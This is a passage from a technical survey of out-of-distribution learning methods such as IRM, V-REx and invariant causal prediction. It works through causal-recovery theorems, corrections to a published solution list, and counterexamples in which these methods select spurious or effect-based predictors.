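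Invariant causal prediction, an older procedure that searches over subsets of variables, succeeds in case (c). With enough data, it keeps {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, since both regressions have stable coefficients and residuals, and reports the variable they share, X₁. V-REx and IRM choose the most accurate invariant predictor, which also uses the effect, X₂. The older procedure identifies no variables in the other three cases, so it is not better overall. In (a), the distribution of Y does not change, so the empty subset passes the test and the passing subsets share no variable. In (b) and (d), every subset fails, including {X₁}, whose residual variance changes.

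**Case (d): the noise in Y and in its effect change together.** The difference between the risks is 3[(1 − b₂)² + b₂²]. The two squares cannot both be zero, so no predictor has equal risks and the V-REx penalty is never zero. The sum of the risks and their variance are both lowest at (½, ½), so V-REx returns this predictor for any β, as does ERM.

IRM's condition holds when b₂ is 0 or ½ and b₁ + b₂ is 0 or 1. Of these solutions, IRM selects (½, ½), whose average risk of 1.25 is half that of the causal predictor. This solution meets the condition because the two measurement errors grow in the same proportion across environments, so the best weights for the measurements stay the same. IRM's tolerance of changing noise in Y therefore does not guarantee that it finds the cause.

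### Corrections to a published list of solutions

In an appendix, Eastwood and colleagues list the equal-risk solution for every combination of changing variances, and Robey (2024) repeats the list in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. For case (c), they correctly find that b₁ + b₂ must equal 1, but wrongly put the minimum at an endpoint. They give the solution as the causal predictor if s_Y is smaller than s₂ and the anti-causal predictor if it is larger. If s_Y equals s₂, they say that every weighted average of the two predictors ties for the lowest risk.

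The risk along this line is (1 − b₂)²·s_Y + b₂²·s₂, a parabola whose minimum lies strictly between the endpoints whenever both variances are positive. For example, if s_Y = 1 and s₂ = 4, the list gives the causal predictor, whose risk is 1, but the true solution is (0.8, 0.2), whose risk is 0.8. If both variances are 1, the midpoint is the unique minimum, with a risk of ½, and both endpoints have a risk of 1.

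With the correction, V-REx, EQRM and IRM all put some weight on X₂ unless s_Y is zero. In the published account, V-REx and EQRM find the cause when it predicts Y better than the effect does, and a summary table in the same appendix marks causal recovery as possible for IRM too. Robey also cites this case as an example of how causal recovery can fail when Y has an effect among the inputs and nobody intervenes on it. The correction makes the example stronger, because the failure no longer depends on which noise is larger.

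Other entries in the list need a qualification when there are only two domains. The listed result that no equal-risk solution exists when s_Y and s₂ both change holds if they change in the same direction, as in case (d). But if s_Y rises from 1 to 4 while s₂ falls from 4 to 1, the predictor (½, ½) has a risk of 1.25 in both domains. V-REx would pick this predictor, while IRM would pick the causal predictor, with risks of 1 and 4.

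The list gives the causal predictor as the solution when s₁ and s₂ both change, but both methods can choose a different predictor if the changes are in opposite directions. Suppose s₁ falls from 4 to 1 while s₂ rises from 1 to 4, with s_Y fixed at 1. The predictors (⅔, ⅙) and (1, ⅙) then each have a risk of 0.83 in both domains, which is below the causal predictor's risk of 1. IRM picks roughly (0.86, 0.17), with an average risk of 0.77.

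These solutions exist because a gain from one change happens to offset a loss from the other. A third domain rules them out for both methods, unless its changes in s₁ and s₂ are in the same proportion as before. The general version of this requirement is called general position.

### A mixture that satisfies IRM's condition

IRM's success in case (b) depends on the size of s₁ relative to s₂. Changing s_Y forces b₂ to be 0 or 1. The value b₂ = 1 was impossible only because −b₁(1 + b₁)·s₁ = s₂ had no real solution for b₁, but it has one whenever s₁ is at least four times s₂.

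Take s₁ = 6.25 and s₂ = 1, and let s_Y go from 1 to 4 as before. The predictor (−0.2, 1) then meets IRM's condition:

0.8 × 0.2 × 6.25 + 0 − 1 = 0.

The predictor (−0.2, 1) has a risk of 0.2² × 6.25 + 1 = 1.25 in both domains, while the causal predictor's average risk is still 2.5. IRM therefore picks (−0.2, 1), which relies almost entirely on the effect.

When the noise is normally distributed, the mixture Z = X₂ − 0.2X₁ also satisfies the exact form of IRM, so the weakness of IRMv1's one-number test does not explain the result. The variance of Z and its covariance with Y both equal 5 + s_Y. The best coefficient for predicting Y from Z is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 1 for every value of s_Y. With normal noise, the expected value of Y given Z is therefore exactly Z in all these domains. Copying X₂ overshoots slightly because X₂ contains the extra noise N₂. Subtracting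 a fifth of X₁ corrects for this, and the size of the correction depends only on s₁ and s₂, which are the same in both domains.

As s₁ increases, IRM's solution changes abruptly. With s₂ = 1 and s_Y going from 1 to 4, IRM picks the causal predictor as long as s₁ is below 4. At s₁ = 4 the mixture (−½, 1) becomes available, with a risk of 2, and IRM switches to it. As s₁ increases further, the solution approaches (0, 1), the predictor V-REx picks. Adding domains in which only s_Y changes would not restore the causal solution, but adding one with a different s₂ would, because it would break the relation the mixture depends on.

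Selecting whole variables instead of mixtures avoids this problem. IRM's condition is a weighted sum:

b₁ × (covariance of X₁ with the residual) + b₂ × (covariance of X₂ with the residual) = 0.

For (−0.2, 1), the two covariances are 1.25 and 0.25, and their weighted sum is zero. A stricter rule requires the covariance to be zero separately for each variable the predictor uses, which excludes this mixture and keeps (1, 0). EILLS, a method for linear models, takes a similar approach. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes it as adding a penalty to the least-squares risk that discourages dependence between the residuals and the input variables across domains.

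Comparing ordinary regressions in the two domains leads to the same result.

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients when s_Y = 1 | Coefficients when s_Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Only the regression on X₁ is stable. However, the stricter rule does not help in cases (c) and (d), because the regression on both variables is stable there and more accurate than the regression on X₁. The rule also requires meaningful variables to choose from, which images do not provide.

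### Finding the cause or keeping the error stable

In case (b), the methods give opposite answers, and which is better depends on the purpose. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that invariant functions are better for finding the causes of Y, because they require weaker assumptions about noise. Invariant risks are better for making predictions whose accuracy is stable across domains.

Someone who wants to change Y needs the causal predictor, which correctly implies that raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit on average. Intervening to raise X₂ does not change Y, but for a one-unit increase in X₂, (0, 1) would forecast a one-unit increase in Y, and the mixture (½, ½) from case (c) would forecast half a unit. Krueger and colleagues, whose aim is prediction, agree that choosing interventions requires a causal model.

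For prediction alone, the anti-causal predictor can be the safer choice. Suppose new domains differ only in s_Y, which has no upper limit. The causal predictor's risk equals s_Y, so it is also unbounded. The risk of the anti-causal predictor (0, 1) stays at s₂. No other linear predictor has a worst case this low, since any with b₂ ≠ 1 has a risk that grows with s_Y.

That advantage disappears if the mechanism that produces X₂ changes. If X₂ becomes a constant k, the risk of (0, 1) is k² + s₁ + s_Y. If X₂ becomes −Y + N₂, the predictor's risk is 4(s₁ + s_Y) + s₂. The causal predictor does not use X₂, so neither change affects its risk. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any such change but limit the noise in Y, which favours the causal predictor. They note that the limit is unnecessary if each domain's risk is measured against its own baseline.

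Many applications may fall between these extremes. Suppose that the equations keep their form and that the noise variances s_Y and s₂ are at most C and D, respectively. Raising a variance never lowers the risk, so every predictor does worst when all the variances are at their highest. The best worst-case predictor has weights D/(C + D) on X₁ and C/(C + D) on X₂, and its risk is at most CD/(C + D). If both limits are 4, its worst-case risk is 2, whereas that of the causal and anti-causal predictors is 4.

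## Theorems on when each method recovers the causes

In the three-variable model, whether V-REx or IRM returns the causal predictor depends on which noise variances change. Several theorems extend this analysis to any number of inputs and state how the domains must differ for equal risks, or an invariant function, to leave only one predictor. Most of them assume unlimited data in each domain and an exact solution to the method's optimisation problem, so they do not show whether gradient descent finds that solution.

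### Equal residual distributions

Peters and colleagues proved the first of these results, for invariant causal prediction. They assume a linear SEM with normal noise and no hidden variables. They also assume that one training domain has no interventions, that each input has a domain in which an intervention acts on that input alone, and that no intervention acts on Y. An intervention may hold the input at a constant other than its usual mean, shift it by a constant, or change the size of its noise. With enough data, the procedure then returns exactly the direct causes of Y.

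The proof starts from a predictor with the wrong coefficients. Let u_j be the causal coefficient of X_j minus the predictor's coefficient. The residual is then

u₁X₁ + … + u_dX_d + N,

where N is the noise in Y and d is the number of inputs. Among the inputs with a non-zero u_j, at least one has no influence on any of the others. Call it X_j, and consider the domain that holds X_j at a constant z. Inputs further downstream may change too, but their u is zero, so the only term that changes in the residual is u_jX_j. The mean of the residual moves by u_j times the difference between z and the usual mean of X_j. The residuals therefore have different distributions in the two domains, and the test rejects the predictor. Only the causal coefficients survive, and d + 1 domains are enough.

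### Equal risks when inputs are held constant

Krueger and colleagues adapt this argument to equal risks, which requires comparing mean squared residuals instead of whole distributions. If W stands for the rest of the residual, the risk in a domain that holds X_j at z is

u_j²z² + 2u_j·z·E[W] + E[W²].

W does not depend on z, so the risk is quadratic in z and takes any given value at most twice, unless u_j is zero. Three domains that hold X_j at three different constants therefore cannot all have the same risk unless u_j is zero. Repeating the argument for each upstream input in turn shows that every coefficient must be causal. This requires three interventions per input, or 3d domains in total.

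With that many domains, only the causal coefficients give equal risk in every domain, so the method doesn't have to favour low risk to recover them. Krueger and colleagues assume a linear SEM with normal noise, but their calculation uses only means and mean squares, so the noise need not be normal. The calculation also holds when a hidden variable causes both Y and some input, as long as the interventions don't affect that variable. Its influence on Y becomes part of N.

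Two interventions per input can be too few to recover the causes. Suppose Y has variance 1 and no causes, and two inputs, X₂ and X₃, are effects of Y. Each equals Y plus independent noise of variance ¼. One domain has no interventions, and each of the other four holds either X₂ or X₃ at ½ or −½. The predictor ⅔(X₂ + X₃) then has these errors (prediction minus Y).

| Domain | Mean error | Variance of the error | Risk |
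|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| X₂ or X₃ held at ½ | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| X₂ or X₃ held at −½ | −1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

The risk is the variance plus the square of the mean, and the two changes cancel. Since Y has no causes, the causal predictor outputs zero and has a risk of 1. The strict form of V-REx therefore picks ⅔(X₂ + X₃), which uses only effects of Y. Invariant causal prediction rejects this predictor because the mean of its residuals changes across domains. IRM also rejects it, because its predictions have the wrong scale in the first domain. The only linear predictor that meets IRM's condition in all five domains is zero. Holding X₂ at a third value, such as 1, would raise the risk of ⅔(X₂ + X₃) to ⅔, and V-REx would then reject it.

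### Equal risks under every intervention

A second theorem by Krueger and colleagues does not assume linearity and covers any SEM, with predictors that output a probability distribution for Y. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic loss, so only the true distribution achieves the lowest expected loss. The domains must include every possible intervention on the inputs, and Y must be equally hard to predict at every input value. Under these conditions, the predictor with the lowest risk among those with the same risk in every domain is the true distribution of Y given its causes.

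The causal predictor has the same expected loss at every input value, so its risk is equal across domains however the inputs are distributed. Any other predictor is wrong at some input value x, and its risk is higher than the causal predictor's in the domain where all inputs are fixed at x. If the other predictor also has equal risks across domains, its risk is therefore higher than the causal predictor's in every domain.

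These assumptions are hard to meet. The theorem assumes infinitely many domains, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the principle. It also assumes that the outcome is equally hard to predict at every input value. For a 0/1 outcome under the logarithmic loss, this means the probability of a 1 can take only two values, p and 1 − p. A label with a constant error rate meets this condition, but a disease whose probability rises gradually with age does not.

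The second half of the proof does not need equal risks. Any predictor other than the causal one has a higher worst-case risk over these domains, so ordinary worst-case training on all of them would also recover the causal predictor. Equalising risks can improve on this only when the training domains are a small part of the domains that could occur.

### A condition on covariances

Eastwood and colleagues replace the list of interventions with a more general condition. They assume that Y is a linear function of observed inputs plus noise N, and that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain (domain homoskedasticity). The inputs can depend on each other, and on Y, in any way. Let u again be the vector of differences between the causal coefficients and those of some predictor, and let u·X stand for u₁X₁ + … + u_dX_d. The predictor's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the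 causal predictor, is

E[(u·X)²] + 2E[N(u·X)].

The first term, the added risk from moving away from the causal coefficients, is never negative. The second can be negative if the inputs carry information about the noise in Y, as effects of Y do. A predictor can replace the causal one only if its excess risk, which is quadratic in u in each domain, is the same in every domain and is zero or less. If u = 0 is the only solution, the causal predictor is the only one with the lowest risk among predictors whose risk is the same in every domain. V-REx then approaches it as β grows without limit, and EQRM as α approaches 1.

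The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because any other solution gives a predictor with equal risks that does at least as well as the causal one. The theorem therefore largely restates its conclusion in terms of covariances. Researchers also cannot check the condition directly on data, because N is unknown until the causal coefficients are known. The condition is useful because it shows which kinds of domain are informative.

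Changing only the variance of a cause is not informative enough. In the three-variable model, with the noise variances of Y and X₂ equal to 1, the excess risk is

s₁(u₁ + u₂)² + 2u₂² + 2u₂.

If s₁ changes between domains, this stays equal only when u₁ = −u₂. The remaining expression, 2u₂² + 2u₂, is zero or negative for every u₂ from −1 to 0, so the system has a line of solutions from the causal predictor to the anti-causal one. If s₂ changes instead, the only solution is u = 0.

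The same calculation shows how many interventions each input needs. In the table, X_j is the most downstream input with a non-zero u_j, and all inputs have mean zero in the domain without interventions.

| Intervention on X_j | Change in excess risk | Interventions per input |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant z | z²u_j² | 1 |
| Multiply its own noise term, N_j, by σ | (σ² − 1)·u_j²·E[N_j²] | 1 |
| Multiply the whole variable by σ | can be zero for one value of σ other than 1 | 2 |
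| Hold it at a constant | can be zero for two constants | 3 |

Eastwood and colleagues derive the first three rows. For the last row, they claim that one intervention per input is enough, and present this as an improvement on the three that Krueger and colleagues require. The example with two effects of Y contradicts this claim. Their derivation accounts for the effect that is held constant but omits the correlation between N and the other effects. The claim is correct if at most one input is an effect of Y and there are no hidden common causes.

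They also point out that only the effects of Y generally need interventions. This holds for shifts by a constant. The remaining inputs only need to meet the usual requirement for regression, that none is an exact linear combination of the others in the pooled data. If no input is an effect of Y and no variables are hidden, a single domain is enough to identify the causal coefficients, but then ERM finds them too.

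### Equal risk is an extra demand

Neither equal risk for the causal predictor nor an invariant conditional mean implies the other. In the three-variable model, a change in s_Y leaves the conditional mean of Y given its cause invariant but makes the causal predictor's risks unequal. Conversely, the risks can be equal when the conditional mean changes. Suppose that Y has a single cause X of variance 1, and that Y = X + N in the first domain and Y = −X + N in the second, with noise N of variance 1 in both. Each domain's own causal predictor then has a risk of 1, but that predictor is X in the first domain and −X in the second.

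The only linear predictor with equal risks in these two domains always outputs zero. Its risk is 2 in both domains, and it is optimal in neither.

The causal-recovery theorems exclude this case because they assume the causal coefficients are fixed across domains. The conditional mean of Y given its causes is then the same function in every domain, but equal risk requires an additional assumption about the noise.

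### From training domains to all domains

Arjovsky and colleagues build the weaker assumption into their definition of a valid intervention, which must leave the causal graph without cycles and the expected value of Y given its causes unchanged. The variance of Y given its causes may change but must stay within a finite range. The set of all domains then contains every domain that valid interventions can produce. They assert that a predictor is invariant across this set exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and exactly when it has the lowest worst-case risk.

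IRM uses data only from the training domains, so it needs a result showing that invariance across those domains extends to the rest. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves such a result for linear models.

- Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of the features Z₁. Its variance can differ between domains.
- Other features, Z₂, can have any relation to Z₁ and to ε, and this relation can change between domains.
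- The d observed inputs are a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, from which some linear map can recover Z₁.

Because of the mixing, individual inputs need not be meaningful variables. The set-up does not require normal noise, particular interventions or even a causal graph.

Now take a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent features of the input. Suppose that one linear top layer on these features is optimal in every training domain. If the training domains are in *general position* of degree r, the resulting predictor is invariant in all domains. General position has two parts. There must be more than d − r + d/r training domains. In addition, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

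E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε],

one from each training domain, must span more than d − r dimensions.

For a candidate predictor, x is the difference between its coefficients and those of the target predictor γ·Z₁. Each vector then contains the average products of the inputs with the prediction error in one domain. If the top layer is optimal, the error is uncorrelated with every feature that the representation keeps, so each vector must lie in the d − r dimensions that a representation of rank r discards. If the candidate differed from the target, general position would make the vectors span more than d − r dimensions, so the candidate must be the target.

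This argument requires only that Y have a fixed linear relation to Z₁ in all the domains under consideration, so Z₁ need not be the causes of Y. Suppose that in the three-variable model only the variance of X₁ can change, and that all the noise is normal, with the other two variances equal to 1. Then Y equals the average of X₁ and X₂ plus noise that is independent of this average. The average meets the assumptions on Z₁ just as X₁ does, although it mixes a cause with an effect. The theorem therefore shows that invariance across the training domains extends to a given set of domains. To conclude that the invariant predictor is causal, one must also assume that Z₁ consists of the causes.

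### What general position demands

With ten inputs, the theorem requires 20 domains for a representation of rank 1, 8 for rank 5 and 3 for rank 9. Higher ranks need fewer domains because the top layer must satisfy one equation per feature in each domain, so each domain rules out more candidates.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that one can rewrite a linear invariant predictor with a representation of rank higher than 1, even though IRMv1 uses a single number as its top layer. The highest possible rank is d minus the number of dimensions that the gradients of the domains' risks span. For example, if one of ten inputs is an effect of Y and nothing is hidden, the causal predictor's error correlates only with that input, so all the gradients point in one direction and the predictor has a representation of rank 9. The theorem with three domains applies to this representation but does not rule out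 false solutions of lower rank.

The domains must also differ in the right ways. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so treating them as separate domains adds nothing. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable creates differences, but it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the relation of interest.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, for any given covariances between inputs and noise, the input matrices E[XXᵀ] that violate general position form a set of measure zero. Given enough domains, matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution over all possible ones would therefore satisfy general position with probability one. But structural models do not produce matrices in this way. For x = (−1, 1) in the three-variable model, the vector in the definition is (0, s₂) in every domain, whatever the three noise variances are. These vectors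 span only one dimension, and general position of degree 1 requires two, so adding domains that differ only in their noise variances never satisfies the condition. At least one domain would have to change something else, such as how strongly X₂ responds to Y.

IRM nevertheless finds the cause in this model from two domains when only s₂ changes. General position is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and the theorem does not explain many of IRM's successes. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic about the number of domains and report that two were often enough in their experiments. They tried to formulate a non-linear version of general position but could not prove that it usually holds.

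### Quasi-causal variables and non-linear relations

A different function-invariance method comes with a guarantee for non-linear relations, at the price of requiring meaningful input variables. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, assume that

Y = m*(X_S*) + ε, with E[ε | X_S*] = 0 in every domain.

The subset of inputs S* and the function m* are unknown but the same in every domain. The noise can vary with the domain and the inputs, as long as its mean given X_S* stays zero. The variables in S* are called "quasi-causal" because the definition refers only to a stable conditional mean, not to a causal graph.

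Their estimator, FAIR, trains a predictor g against one adversary per domain. Each adversary tries to predict the error Y − g(X), and can use only the variables that g uses. The objective is the prediction loss plus γ times the sum over domains of

E[(Y − g)·f_e − f_e²/2],

where f_e is the adversary's function in domain e, and γ is here the weight of the penalty. The adversary's best choice is the gap between g and the domain's own conditional mean of Y given the same variables. At that choice, the penalty is half the mean squared gap. It is zero in all domains only if g equals the conditional mean everywhere.

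This test is stricter than the one in IRMv1. If each adversary could only use multiples of g, the penalty in a domain would be the squared IRMv1 derivative divided by 8E[g²]. A more flexible adversary can detect errors that no rescaling of the predictions can correct.

The theorem's main condition on the domains is that, whenever adding a set of variables to S* would bias the pooled regression, the conditional mean of Y given that set differs between at least two domains. S* is then, in effect, the largest set with an invariant conditional mean, apart from variables that don't affect the prediction. With enough data and a large enough γ, and sometimes with only two domains, the estimator selects all of S*, possibly with some harmless extra variables, and excludes every set that would cause bias.

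The required γ depends on how much bias a misleading set of variables causes and how much the set's relation to Y varies between domains. The hardest sets to exclude cause a large bias but have a relation to Y that varies little. Gu and colleagues prove that, once the sample is large enough, the error with a γ above the threshold falls at the same rate as in regression with S* known in advance, so a user can choose a larger γ than may be needed.

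Invariant causal prediction needs more variation between domains because it returns only the variables that all stable subsets share. When only s₂ changes in the three-variable model, the empty set is stable, so the method returns no variables. Adding the empty set to S* causes no bias, so FAIR's condition still identifies X₁. FAIR also selects whole variables, so it avoids the mixture that IRM produces when only s_Y changes and s₁ is large.

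Quasi-causal variables can still include effects. If only s₁ changes and the noise is normal, S* contains X₂ as well as X₁. For this case, Gu and colleagues prove that a largest invariant set always exists under any non-degenerate interventions on the inputs of an SEM. Its contents depend on the causal graph and on which variables the interventions target. They call its members "pragmatic direct causes" and give a necessary and sufficient condition for these to be the true direct causes. This is consistent with Patel's description of the stable subsets, in which any variables other than the parents of Y add nothing to the prediction once the domains vary enough.

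Prior knowledge can further reduce the number of domains needed. For instance, a user who knows that m* is linear or additive can restrict g to such functions without restricting the adversary to them. In some models, this identifies m* from a single domain, because a predictor that uses the wrong variables leaves a pattern in its errors that the adversary can detect.

The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the minimax problem. Finding it involves choosing a subset of variables, and the same group later proved that a linear version of the problem is NP-hard. In practice, Gu and colleagues replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation and alternate gradient steps for the predictor and the adversaries. The theorem does not cover this procedure, so their evidence that it works comes from simulations and data examples.

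### When IRM has the lowest worst-case risk

IRM was originally meant to minimise worst-case risk, which a predictor can do without identifying any causes. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) divides the inputs into two groups, here called A and B. The set of all domains contains every joint distribution in which Y has one fixed conditional distribution given A, so the inputs in B can have any relation to A and Y.

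Over this set, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk under squared error than E[Y | A]. For every domain, the set also contains one in which A and Y are unchanged but B is independent noise. No predictor can beat E[Y | A] in that second domain, and E[Y | A] has the same risk in both, so using B cannot lower the worst-case risk.

Toyota and Fukumizu prove that any solution of IRM's constrained problem attains this minimum, under four conditions.

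- Any continuous representation that is invariant across the training domains is also invariant across all domains.
- Between them, the training domains cover every possible value of A.
- The representation has more dimensions than A.
- The conditional density of Y given A is continuous.

The main step in the proof shows that a continuous representation can be invariant across all these domains only if it depends on A alone. The first condition then implies that the representation IRM learns ignores B. Among predictors based on A, E[Y | A] has the lowest training risk, and the remaining conditions ensure that the model can represent this function and learn it for every value of A.

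A second theorem covers classification with the cross-entropy loss. Instead of the condition on the density, it requires that at least two classes be possible at every value of A. A clear photograph in which the animal's shape determines the label would violate this requirement.

The result depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that the training domains already reveal every unstable relation. General position is meant to guarantee this for linear models. Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for their more general setting are still unknown.

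This version of IRM is also stricter than the original because it requires the whole conditional distribution of Y given the features to match across domains, not just the conditional mean. This rules out changes in the noise of Y, which IRM was designed to allow. Without this restriction, the conclusion can fail, as it does in the three-variable model when s_Y can grow without limit and the equation for X₂ never changes.

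### The assumptions compared

In the table, "equal causal risk" means that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain. Z₁, S* and A are the stable features or inputs in their respective theorems, and they are the causes of Y only under further assumptions.

| Theorem | Relation of Y to its predictors | Training domains | Noise in Y | Hidden common causes | What the theorem identifies |
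|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | One without interventions and one per input | Same distribution everywhere | Excluded | All direct causes |
| Krueger and colleagues, first theorem | Linear | Each input held at three constants | Equal causal risk | Excluded, but the proof tolerates them | Causal coefficients |
| Krueger and colleagues, second theorem | Any | Every intervention on the inputs | Y equally hard to predict at every input value | Excluded | Distribution of Y given its causes |
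| Eastwood and colleagues | Linear | Any for which the quadratic system has only the zero solution | Equal causal risk | Allowed if the system still has only the zero solution | Causal coefficients |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Linear; inputs can be mixtures | More than d − r + d/r, in general position | Variance can change between domains | Allowed for features outside Z₁ | The invariant predictor based on Z₁ |
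| Gu and colleagues | Any function of S* that the network can approximate | At least two in which any set that would cause bias is unstable | Can vary with domain and input | Allowed for variables outside S* | S*, perhaps with harmless extras, and m* |
| Toyota and Fukumizu | Any continuous relation to A | Reveal every unstable representation and cover all values of A | Same distribution given A | Allowed if the distribution of Y given A stays fixed | A predictor with the lowest worst-case risk |

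## Counterexamples and failure theorems

The theorems so far give assumptions under which a method works, but most do not cover what happens when those assumptions fail. Other proofs construct predictors that satisfy a method's condition, exactly or nearly, but still rely on features that are misleading in a new domain. A better algorithm could prevent failures caused by simplifying IRM to IRMv1, but not those caused by having too few domains or by IRM's principle itself.

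### Fewer domains than spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification with hidden features. The label Y is 1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. Given Y, the stable features are normally distributed, and their mean is Y times a fixed vector. The spurious features are also normally distributed given Y, but their mean is Y times a vector that differs between domains, and their variance may differ too. The observed input is an invertible function of all these features, and data are unlimited.

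Suppose that this function is linear and that there are d_e spurious features. With more than d_e training domains, every non-trivial linear solution of IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With d_e domains or fewer, and linearly independent means, some solution uses the spurious features and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on the stable features. IRM selects the solution with the lowest risk, so it returns a predictor that relies on spurious features. In the same model, the general-position theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more domains than this result does, and it does not cover cases with fewer domains than it requires.

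For example, suppose there is one stable feature with mean Y and two spurious ones, all with variance 1. The spurious means are 3Y and Y in the first domain, and Y and 3Y in the second. Neither spurious feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean 4Y and variance 2 given Y in both domains. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that uses the sign of the sum has an error rate of 0.2%, compared with 16% for one that uses the sign of the stable feature. In a new domain where both spurious means change sign, the error rate of the classifier that uses the sum rises to 99.8%.

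When the variances are equal, such a sum exists whenever the domains' mean vectors lie on one line or, with more features, on one hyperplane. Any two points lie on a line, but a third usually falls off it, so a third domain normally removes the false solution. By the same reasoning, 100 spurious features require 101 domains. In simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a predictor that used only spurious features beat the stable one until the number of domains approached d_e. When the spurious features had variance 1, the stable predictor overtook it once the number of domains reached about d_e minus the number of stable features.

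The argument also applies to risk-invariance methods, with some qualifications. In the example, the sum has the same distribution given Y in both domains, so any classifier based on it has equal risks, and the V-REx penalty does not exclude it at any weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for up to d_e domains if the variance of the spurious features does not change. If it does change, they construct a different predictor, also based only on spurious features, with the same error rate in every domain. However, V-REx usually equalises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, not the error rate. They do not prove that more than d_e domains are enough for V-REx. Changing noise does not cause these failures, because the stable predictor has the same risk in every domain of this model.

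### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

If the input is a non-linear function of the features, a flexible network can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor in three steps.

1. Around the mean of the spurious features in each domain, for each label, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, discard the spurious features and predict from the stable ones.
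3. Outside the balls, keep all the features and predict as ERM would.

In high dimensions, nearly all the mass of a normal distribution lies at about the same distance from its mean, so balls with a radius not much larger than that distance contain nearly all of it. With 1,000 spurious features and a radius 1.22 times the typical distance, the theorem's bound on the share of training examples outside the balls is about 3 in 100 trillion. IRM's gradient penalty shrinks roughly with the square of this share, so it is practically zero. The same construction works for V-REx. The predictor's error rates can differ between domains only because of the examples outside the balls, so the variance of these rates is at most a quarter of the squared share.

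In a new domain whose means are far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. The required distance is only slightly more than the typical distance between training domains. If the link between the spurious features and the label reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least roughly 97.5% of examples.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it, and a network with a restricted architecture may be unable to represent it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on domains that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them. Still, neither the training risk nor the penalty can distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one. Any guarantee for non-linear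 models therefore needs an assumption about the domains or the network that rules this predictor out. Toyota and Fukumizu, for example, assume that invariance across the training domains extends to all domains.

### The two-bit example

Kamath and colleagues examine a problem in which IRMv1 fails even though two domains are enough to identify every invariant predictor. It is a simplified version of the coloured-digit task from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit's shape and equals −Y with probability α and Y otherwise. X₂ represents the colour and equals −Y with probability β and Y otherwise. Only β changes between domains. Drawing X₁ first and then flipping its sign with probability α to get Y gives the same distribution, so one can think of X₁ as the cause of Y.

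Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, and consider the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

For this to hold at two different values of b, the terms with b and the terms without b must balance separately:

- 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂
- w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁

If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0, which gives the zero predictor, or a, which gives the causal predictor aX₁. If w₂ is not zero, then w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²), which gives two more solutions whenever a² > ½, or equivalently when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. These false solutions therefore appear only when the stable input is a strong signal. They do not exist in the original coloured-digit task, where α = 0.25.

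The table uses α = 0.1 and training domains with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. In the test domain, β = 0.9, so the colour usually indicates the wrong label. Risks are half the mean squared error, as in the paper. If both inputs change sign, so does the output.

| Predictor | Output for X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Output for X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
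| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (causal) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Strict IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 puts more weight on the colour X₂ than ERM does (0.33 instead of 0.25) and does worse in the test domain. Raising the penalty weight moves the solution further from the causal predictor. Adding more domains of the same kind does not help either, because the false solution satisfies the condition for every β. The false solution also has a lower risk than the causal predictor when β is below about 0.28.

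The false solution is not invariant in IRM's original sense. When the inputs disagree and X₁ = 1, it predicts 0.29, but the mean of Y is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second. When both inputs are 1, it predicts 0.96, but the means are 0.95 and 0.93. Its predictions are too small in the first case and too large in the second, and within each domain these errors cancel in the single average that IRMv1 checks. Exact IRM checks each value separately and rejects this predictor, so the failure comes from the surrogate. Kamath and colleagues find the same failure under the logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

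### Where IRM's own principle fails

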